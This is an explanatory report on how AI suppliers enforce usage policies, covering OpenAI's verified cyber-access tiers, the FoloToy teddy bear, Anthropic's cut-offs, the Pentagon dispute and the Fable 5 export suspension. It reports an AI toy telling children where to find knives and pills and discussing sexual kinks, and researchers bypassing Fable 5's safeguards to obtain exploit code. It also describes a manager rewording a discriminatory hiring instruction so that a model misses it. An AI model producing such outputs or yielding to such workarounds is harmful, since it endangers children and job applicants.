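The limit of one verification per person should reduce displacement. If OpenAI barred Pellworth, the founder could not verify a new company under her own name, though she could ask one of her five colleagues to do it. The check doesn't stop a barred builder who can manage with models that don't require verification.

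#### Looser safeguards for approved users

OpenAI asks more of customers who want help with hacking. Security staff look for weaknesses to fix them, but their requests can look the same as a criminal's. A model that refuses all such requests is no use to defenders, and many have complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI responded with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had passed its checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced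 two tiers of access, now called Blue and Red. The programme is now called Daybreak Access.

Applicants must fill in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, which covers their identity and professional use. Individuals also show government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company, and OpenAI considers other signals, such as whether their device is secure. OpenAI then weighs the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity in general. At the Blue level, OpenAI reduces refusals on its mainline models for verified defensive work.

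After approval, the ordinary safeguards stay in place except where an administrator enables the access for a particular user or API project. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user must also switch on the reduced refusals. A company can therefore loosen safeguards for its security team and keep the ordinary ones for its customer-service agent.

Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026). A thief can no longer get in with a stolen password, and a member can't sell access just by sharing theirs. Members without a passkey go back to the standard level of access.

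Such a programme, like Anthropic's for cybersecurity and the life sciences, lets the supplier withdraw special access, which is a milder penalty than closing an account. Suppose a security firm earns $30,000 a month from tests that the standard model refuses to help with, and would need four months to find a replacement. Losing the special access would cost it $120,000, even if it kept its ordinary account. A supplier may be more willing to impose this penalty than to cut off the whole company, and that willingness would also raise the chance of punishment, p. The penalty would not affect Pellworth, which has no use for a less restricted hacking model.

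Enrolment doesn't guarantee good conduct. The fentanyl makers enrolled doctors and reported that in five years they had removed none for inappropriate prescribing. OpenAI has an advantage over those makers because it can examine what members ask its models to do. But a member can lie about having permission to test a particular network, and OpenAI tells applicants that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

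### A toy maker that lost access

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of toys that talk to children through an AI model. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It told the researchers where to find knives and pills, and how to light a match. When they mentioned sexual "kinks", it described several and asked which they would like to explore.

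OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), OpenAI said that its rules "apply to every developer using our API" and that it monitored and enforced them. But it acted only after PIRG reported the problem, much as app stores removed nudify apps after outsiders tested them.

FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit. Two weeks after PIRG's report, its AI teddy bear, Kumma, was on sale again at the same price, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

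Other reporters found signs that FoloToy still had access to OpenAI's models, or had regained it. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that the models owners could choose for the bear included two versions of the newer GPT-5.1. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

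The Kumma bear seems to have improved. In December, PIRG reported that it no longer discussed kinks or explained how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy credited stronger filters and a week of testing, while Landymore thought that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 accounted for much of the change.

It is hard to say how much the suspension contributed, because FoloToy also faced worldwide reports that its teddy bear discussed fetishes with children. The suspension alone probably cost FoloToy little, because it had paused sales anyway and the bear could already run on a model from the French company Mistral. The bear had told PIRG's researchers where to find knives and pills while running on that model. A toy maker that can switch suppliers through a menu has a very small cut-off loss, L.

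#### How suppliers vet toy makers

PIRG then tested the suppliers for a March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" when PIRG signed up for developer access, according to Futurism. They required just basic details such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

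Anthropic has extra rules for products that serve minors, but *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that developers who sign up as individuals never see them. A question at sign-up also depends on an honest answer, as Apple's privacy labels do. It could still give a supplier a list of builders to examine first and make it harder for a builder to claim later that it had misunderstood.

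PIRG built simulated teddy-bear chatbots in under 15 minutes across three major platforms, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised online as using leading AI models. Some of those claims may have been false, but if most were true, OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy four months earlier had not deterred other toy makers from using such models.

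Some of those toy makers may not have broken any rule. The developers bar young children from using their chatbots, but often let other companies build children's products on the same models. A parent who reads that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 may not realise that OpenAI can allow a toy built on the same model.

### Outside tools on Claude subscriptions

In Anthropic's dispute over its subscriptions, the supplier could see the violation and was losing money from it. A Claude subscription costs a flat fee of up to $200 a month, while API customers pay according to how much text they process. Some outside coding tools, such as OpenCode, let subscribers run agents at the flat price by sending requests that appeared to come from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

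One heavy user told a forum that a month of use could cost more than $1,000 through the API, according to VentureBeat. For such a user, the gain from breaking the rule, g, was therefore at least $800 a month. Anthropic's consumer terms had apparently prohibited unauthorised tools since at least February 2024, but the company had rarely enforced this ban.

In January 2026, Anthropic tightened its technical checks, and the tools stopped working with subscriptions. The company did not have to threaten anyone or decide who deserved a penalty. Its automated system also banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic soon lifted all the bans it knew of, according to VentureBeat and PiunikaWeb (2026).

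OpenCode responded by launching its own $200 plan, which reportedly reached the models through a business API, as Anthropic wanted. It also worked with OpenAI to release a version that ran on ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic had stopped the violation on its own service, but some users switched to OpenAI, which supported using OpenCode with a subscription.

In April, Anthropic went further, announcing that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Users could still connect those tools by paying extra or using the API. Anthropic said it lacked the capacity for agents that ran all day. It offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee, or a refund. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying his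 tool's features and then shutting the tool out. Steinberger worked for OpenAI by then, so he had his own interest in the dispute.

In this dispute, Anthropic's technical block took effect at once, after the written term had done little for almost two years. These events do not prove that Anthropic cares more about revenue than about safety. A billing rule is much easier to enforce than a rule on human review, because the violation appears in the request itself. Anthropic also uses technical blocks for safety, such as its filters against dangerous outputs.

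#### Competitors and a coding tool

Anthropic has also acted to protect its commercial position. Its commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product. In August 2025, it withdrew OpenAI's API access after learning that OpenAI was using Claude to benchmark its own models and test their safety responses. In January 2026, staff at xAI, another competitor, lost access to Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

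In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf stopped offering Claude directly to free users, asked customers to supply their own API keys and promoted Google's Gemini as an alternative. Anthropic restored some of the access weeks later. Windsurf could keep operating because it had another model to sell, but a company whose whole product depended on Claude would have had much more trouble adapting in that time.

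These cut-offs affected well-known companies, and none was imposed because of harm to the public. They give builders good reason to believe that Anthropic can withdraw access quickly, but also a reason to support several models, which weakens any later threat to withdraw access over safety.

### What agent makers disclose about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the makers of 30 leading agents had told the public by the end of 2025. The researchers chose general-purpose agents that were already on sale and either came from large companies or had many users. They recorded 45 items of information for each agent, including eight on safety, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

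The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety items (56%). The makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents. Only four agents had a system card (a report on safety tests) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

Those four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that make their own models. None of the companies building on somebody else's model had published such a report, though they made most of the agents in the index. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so those models' suppliers are in a good position to ask for safety reports, but they have not persuaded builders to publish them.

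Missing information doesn't show that a company did no testing. It doesn't usually breach a usage policy either, because these policies mainly cover what builders' agents may do rather than what builders must publish. The index left out specialised agents and most small companies, so it offers no direct evidence about a firm like Pellworth. Small firms may disclose even less, because fewer customers and journalists ask them to.

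The index is more directly relevant to the rule that an agent must identify itself as AI. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent does this by default. Platforms where businesses build their own agents generally left it to those businesses to tell people. Such a business may be two contracts away from the AI developer and know nothing about the rule.

Many of these platforms pass on other safety work in the same way. Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit generally made safeguards optional. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, required a person to approve actions by default when a customer set up an agent, but agents that started automatically could run without approval.

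Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot foresee every use of an agent and the business cannot inspect the model. The main argument for leaving safety duties with the builder was that the builder knew its own product better than others did. When one firm supplies the model, a second the platform and a third the instructions, no single builder has that knowledge.

### Do restrictions survive as models pass downstream?

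A developer that publishes its model's weights relies on a licence to pass its restrictions on to later users. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey did this. The text of these restrictions can spread widely. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used the licence Meta had written for Llama 2.

Enforcing a model licence's restrictions against later users is much harder than passing the restrictions on. Klyman cites an argument that under some of these licences, a company need not enforce the restrictions against the next user, and the original developer cannot sue that user. On this argument, if Meta licensed a model to one company, which adapted it and passed it to a second, which sold it to a third, all three might keep a copy of the restrictions, but only the first would have reason to worry about Meta enforcing them. The licences also depend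 on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects models at all.

Even so, Klyman expects many companies to comply, because they want to avoid legal risk and don't want to generate prohibited content anyway. These companies would comply without enforcement.

A cloud provider that sells access to several models faces a different problem, because each developer has its own rules. For each pair of developers, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 restrictions that both had or both lacked. Anthropic's share was below 60% with every other developer on AWS, so AWS would have had to handle more than 50 differences between Anthropic's rules and those of any other developer.

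Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that cloud providers were enforcing developers' rules. AWS now reserves the right to check for breaches of those rules, which is an improvement in its terms, though not necessarily in practice. It is unknown how many builders have changed their agents as a result.

### Where barred users can go

On 24 November 2026, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

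An illegal reseller sells access to a model without the supplier's permission. Suppose a reseller spreads 500 customers evenly across 50 accounts, and the supplier detects and closes one. Ten customers lose access until the reseller moves them to another account, which may take minutes. The supplier can count this as a ban even though it barely disrupts the reseller. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries can reach resellers who want to operate openly, but OpenAI must first find those who never apply.

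An attacker who runs an open model has no account for the developer to close. How much capability the attacker gives up depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

The NCSC's report shows that attackers have alternatives, but not how many switched because a supplier had barred them. Some may have chosen open models from the start because they were cheap or private. The agency also says the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all of them.

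Pellworth could not easily use an illegal reseller, because a supermarket chain would want to know where its applicants' data went. But it could lawfully switch to an open model if it disliked Anthropic's rule on human review. It would then have to run the model or pay someone to host it, and test the agent again. Bans and identity checks may raise the price criminals pay for resold access. That could still do some good, because the NCSC lists the low cost of these attacks among the attackers' advantages.

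## Whether terms need law behind them, and who may set terms stricter than the law

The fentanyl makers, the card-processing banks and the Dutch web host all earned money from the customers they were supposed to police. They acted most readily when ignoring a violation would have cost them more than stopping it. The law can create such a cost, as it did when the US Justice Department pursued Google over its pharmacy advertisements. Economists then measured how much the resulting ban changed what the public did.

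### Google's ban on uncertified pharmacies

Many Americans buy cheaper medicines from foreign websites, although US law forbids importing drugs that the FDA has not approved. One comparison from 2005 found that leading brand-name drugs cost 43% less in Canada on average. Google sold advertisements to these pharmacies. To exclude the riskier ones, it required a certificate from PharmacyChecker, a private company that accepted both foreign and American pharmacies, but some uncertified sites got through Google's screening.

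The Justice Department found that Google had let unapproved Canadian pharmacies target Americans as early as 2003. In February 2010, under pressure from the Department, Google agreed to refuse advertisements from pharmacies not certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which rejects all foreign pharmacies. Google forfeited $500 million in August 2011.

That sum covered Google's revenue from the Canadian advertisements and the pharmacies' estimated revenue from American customers, so Google lost more than it had gained. If its own share was $100 million, for example, a 20% chance of forfeiting $500 million would have been enough to cancel the gain.

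After the ban, the pharmacies could still appear in Google's ordinary, or "organic", search results, which Google ranks by relevance and does not charge for. Chesnes, Dai and Jin (2014), in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search*, studied whether people clicked on those results instead. They divided the pharmacies into three groups: those with NABP approval, those with a certificate only from PharmacyChecker or a Canadian trade association, and those with no certificate.

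The published version of the study used clicks from 528 health-related searches between September 2008 and September 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Online sponsored ad ban has limited impact on consumer access* (2017). Google had banned all the pharmacies without NABP approval at once, which left no similar pharmacies to compare them with. The researchers therefore built a "synthetic control" for each banned site by combining non-pharmacy health sites whose organic clicks had followed the same trend before the ban. They attributed any later difference between the pharmacy's clicks and its control's to the ban.

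Before the ban, pharmacies with one of the other certificates got 66% of their clicks from advertisements. After the ban, their organic clicks rose by an amount equal to 44% of their previous total clicks. This replaced two-thirds of the clicks they lost and left them with about 78% of their previous total.

The pharmacies with no certificate saw no significant gain in organic clicks. In the 2014 version of the study, they lost organic clicks as well as paid ones, and lost more after the forfeiture. The researchers think the ban may have made these sites harder to find and also made people worry about their safety.

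Chesnes and colleagues say the effect on the other foreign pharmacies was limited because Google had closed only one route to them. People who wanted cheap drugs could search a little longer, and those looking for drugs for chronic conditions, who stood to save the most, switched to organic results most often. Ordinary shoppers seem less persistent. When Google's researchers examined 446 cases in which advertisers paused their advertisements, organic clicks replaced only 11% of the lost traffic.

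The study measured clicks, so it does not show how many people stopped buying or whether anyone avoided a dangerous pill. The ban may have done more good than the click totals suggest, because it most reduced visits to pharmacies nobody had checked. The ban also made it harder to reach some foreign pharmacies that may have been selling genuine medicine for less.

Legal pressure made Google tighten a rule that it had enforced badly for years. But a legal power achieves little if nobody uses it. The FDA could have fined the fentanyl makers but mostly asked them for better data. Even a strict supplier cannot block alternatives that it does not control. A builder who dislikes Anthropic's rules has more of these alternatives than a pharmacy whose ads Google refuses.

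### What the law requires along the AI supply chain

AI suppliers face no close equivalent of the Google case. The main laws in Europe and the United States mostly give suppliers, builders and end users their own duties, and do not directly penalise a supplier for failing to enforce its usage policy against an ordinary builder.

| Law | Applies from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, information about models | August 2025 | Supplier |
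| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | December 2027 | Builder, and the employer as end user |
| EU Product Liability Directive | December 2026 | Supplier and builder |
| California's bar on the "autonomous AI" defence | January 2026 | Supplier, builder and end user |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | January 2027 | Builder and end user |
| US licence rule for AI chips | November 2026 | The chip and data-centre businesses, not builders like Pellworth |

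#### The EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model must give builders enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. This must include the acceptable use policy. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission gained the power to fine suppliers in August 2026.

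The Act puts heavier duties on Pellworth. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and Pellworth would be the "provider" of its agent because it sells the agent under its own name. Pellworth would have to manage the risks, keep technical records and design the agent so that people can oversee it. The supermarket chain, as the "deployer", would have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The usage policies don't specify which firm must supply the reviewer, but the Act requires the employer to do so.

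These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, a European job applicant must rely mainly on older laws, including the data-protection rules that restrict fully automated decisions.

Responsibility can also move when somebody changes a system. Suppose the supermarket chain skips Pellworth and sets up a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to rank its applicants. The chain has then given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider and takes on the duties Pellworth would have had. OpenAI would have to supply the information the chain needs to comply, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore reduce its own legal duties with a sentence in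 its terms, as sceptics would expect.

The test for changing the model itself is much harder to meet. Under the Commission's guidelines, a builder generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If the original training used $90 million of computing, Pellworth would have to spend over $30 million on retraining to become the modified model's provider. If it spent less, it would still be responsible for its agent, but not for the model inside it.

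The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer and from the maker of a defective component, which could be the AI model. Neither company can use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim. Unfair rejection for a job is not this kind of injury, so the directive would help a child hurt by a talking toy much more than a warehouse applicant.

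#### The United States

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Pellworth's agent rejected applicants because of their age, neither Pellworth nor the chain could escape liability by saying that the agent made the decision by itself. They could still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or were less at fault than someone else, so the law does not determine who pays.

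Builders of hiring software also face claims under older discrimination laws. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue a software company on the theory that it acted as an agent for the employers using its screening tools. If courts accept that theory, an applicant could sue Pellworth directly, whatever Pellworth's contract with the chain says about responsibility.

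Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that make decision tools will have to document them for the businesses that use them. Those businesses will have to tell people about adverse decisions and give them a way to ask for human review.

The newest US federal rule has, since 19 November 2026, required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data-centre companies now have a legal reason to find out who their customers are and how much computing power they use. Pellworth has no such duty, and the rule does not cover what its agent does to applicants.

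None of these laws requires Anthropic to check whether the chain's recruiters read CVs. They can still make Anthropic's usage policy more effective by giving builders and employers their own reasons to comply. Even if Anthropic never noticed a violation, Pellworth could face a lawsuit or regulatory action. But the chain may have a stronger reason to insist on proper reviews, because it could afford to pay a large judgment.

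### Lawful games and payment pressure

Suppliers can also forbid what the law permits, and it can be hard to find out who made the decision, as a dispute over video games showed in 2025. In July, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women, published an open letter asking payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to stop processing payments for game stores that sold games about rape and incest.

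Within days, Valve removed many adult games from Steam, the largest store for PC games. A large share of them were about incest. Valve also added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors or the card networks and banks behind them. A week later itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. This affected thousands of works, including some that dealt with sex or abuse without being pornographic. The store later began to restore the free ones, which needed no payment processor.

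Mastercard denied responsibility, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". It did expect merchants to prevent unlawful purchases, including illegal adult content. Visa said that it did not make moral judgments about legal purchases.

Valve gave a different account, saying that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead communicated with the payment processors and their banks. Valve told the processors that it sold only games that were legal to distribute. The processors rejected this and cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, may damage its goodwill.

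Both accounts could be true. Mastercard may never have asked for any particular game to be removed, and processors that feared its fines may have read its vague rule cautiously. The store blamed the processor, the processor pointed to the network's rule, and the network said it allowed everything lawful. Critics of the removals objected that this left game makers with nobody to appeal to. Collective Shout's supporters answered that a payment company is free not to profit from games that present rape as entertainment, and that some of these games may be illegal in some countries.

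The stores could not easily refuse, because most of their customers pay by card and the threat also affected sales of every other game. Valve gave up a small part of its catalogue to protect the rest. A builder who uses an AI model to write adult fiction may face a similar problem if a cloud provider blocks the builder under the model developer's rules, since the provider and the developer can each refer the builder to the other.

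### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A game store has to accept its payment company's terms or lose the ability to take cards, but the US military is a customer that can punish its supplier. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for this work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. By January 2026, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

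These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

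Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

#### The two sides' arguments

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough, because AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

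Hegseth argued mainly about authority. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military.

The Pentagon also said that it could not trust Anthropic. An official wrote in a memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Press reports connected the operation with the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The official concluded that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer spoke in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

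The Pentagon fought hard over terms that Anthropic could not enforce. If such terms had no effect, it could have signed the contract and ignored them. Perhaps an organisation with thousands of lawyers expects to follow what it signs, or expects any breach to be leaked. It may also have objected to the principle, or feared that Anthropic would build the restrictions into a later model. In any of these cases, the terms mattered far more to a large customer than they might to Pellworth.

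#### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because each designation rested on a different law. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, along with the wider bans. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. A few days before the bans, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company immediately after them. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but could not use that choice to justify cutting Anthropic off from other customers.

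On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it requires no bad motive.

Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing tasks the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

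Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". On that reading, it does not cover a company that openly states its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings disagree more about the government's motive than about what the laws mean. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case. But Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had considered a contract term essential and excluded the company for refusing it.

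Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

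#### What the dispute means for suppliers

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the loss was many times the value of the $200 million agreement. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so losing access was disruptive for it too. But it had other suppliers, and it could cause Anthropic losses that an ordinary customer cannot.

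The appeals ruling also creates a problem for people who want suppliers to act as gatekeepers. A supplier needs some control over its model to enforce its terms, and the majority treated that control as a reason to exclude Anthropic. The ruling concerns only government procurement, so it does not stop Anthropic from enforcing its human-review rule against Pellworth. But a supplier that hopes to sell to the military may still hesitate to add safeguards that its customers cannot remove.

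Anthropic's standard policy forbids weapons development, targeting and battlefield management, but both Anthropic and OpenAI can still make exceptions for government customers. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic's talks failed, accepting use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its published terms tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the law permitted.

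### When the government suspended two models

In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic by restricting models that the company considered safe to sell. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

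The Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent all such bypasses, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

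The government had a reason to act before it knew how serious the bypass was. If the method had unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability, attackers could have used it while officials and Anthropic were still studying the report. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. The company said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts.

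Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and faster notice of serious bypasses. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

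The government changed Anthropic's safeguards within three weeks, much faster than outside complaints changed the app stores' handling of nudify apps. It could do this because it had a legal power over one company, which controlled access for every user. The same power would be much less effective against an open model that people had already downloaded.

The order also disrupted builders who had broken no rule. If Pellworth had moved its hiring agent to Fable 5 on release day, it would have lost the model three days later and waited almost three weeks to get it back. It could have switched to an older Claude model, which the order did not affect, but the episode gave builders another reason to keep a second supplier ready.

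## Where the comparisons with AI agents break down

An AI developer can do a few things that no drug maker, card network, app store or cloud host could, but it lacks some of the advantages those companies had.

| | Drug labels | Card payments | App stores | Cloud hosting | AI APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier sees | Sales and reported side effects | Each payment, but not the goods | The submitted app, but little of what its servers do | Traffic, computing use and bills, but mostly not content | The text of each request and reply |
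| Who stands between supplier and end user | A licensed doctor and a pharmacist | The acquirer and the merchant | The app maker | The customer, sometimes a reseller | The builder, sometimes a cloud provider or reseller |
| Cut-off loss | Usually none | A deposit and weeks of card sales | Small for a throwaway app, large for an iPhone business | A few dollars for a spammer, weeks offline for Parler | From almost nothing to millions of dollars |
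| Ease of displacement | Doctors can simply keep prescribing | Hard | Hard on iPhones, easier on Android | Easy for small customers | Easy for small builders, harder for large ones |
| Who pays for harm | The maker for a poor warning, the doctor for careless treatment | The acquirer, then the merchant | Mostly the app maker | Mostly the customer | The builder by contract, though victims may also sue the supplier |
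| Can the supplier block an act in real time? | No | Yes, each payment | Only through the phone's permissions | Whole servers, but rarely single acts | Yes for the model's output, no for what the builder's software does |

### A model that can refuse

An AI model or its supplier may be able to block misuse as it happens. If a manager at the supermarket chain tells Pellworth's agent to reject everyone over 50, the model may refuse even if Pellworth wants it to comply, and Anthropic's filters may also stop the request. A drug, by contrast, has the same effect whether or not the doctor should have prescribed it. Card networks are the closest precedent because they can decline a payment as it happens, but they know little about what the shopper is buying.

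This makes terms stronger because the supplier can enforce part of them without catching or punishing anyone. In the deterrence condition p × L > g, a refusal removes the gain, g.

But a model can refuse an instruction only if it recognises what is wrong with it. The manager could tell the agent to mark down anyone who left school before 1994, which has nearly the same effect without mentioning age. A good model might notice, but a persistent manager could keep trying other wordings.

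Refusals also vary between models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A builder who switches to such a model is no longer bound by the original supplier's contract or limited by its model's refusals.

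### What the text leaves out

A supplier can learn a lot from text alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to analyse 998,481 tool requests from agents on the company's API, along with the surrounding instructions and conversation. Claude judged that 73% of the requests had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

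Anthropic could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same agent session, or whether a trade an agent ordered took place. It also could not see later human review in the customer's own software, and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could therefore wrongly suspect a builder whose product has a careful review screen and trust one whose instructions merely mention a recruiter.

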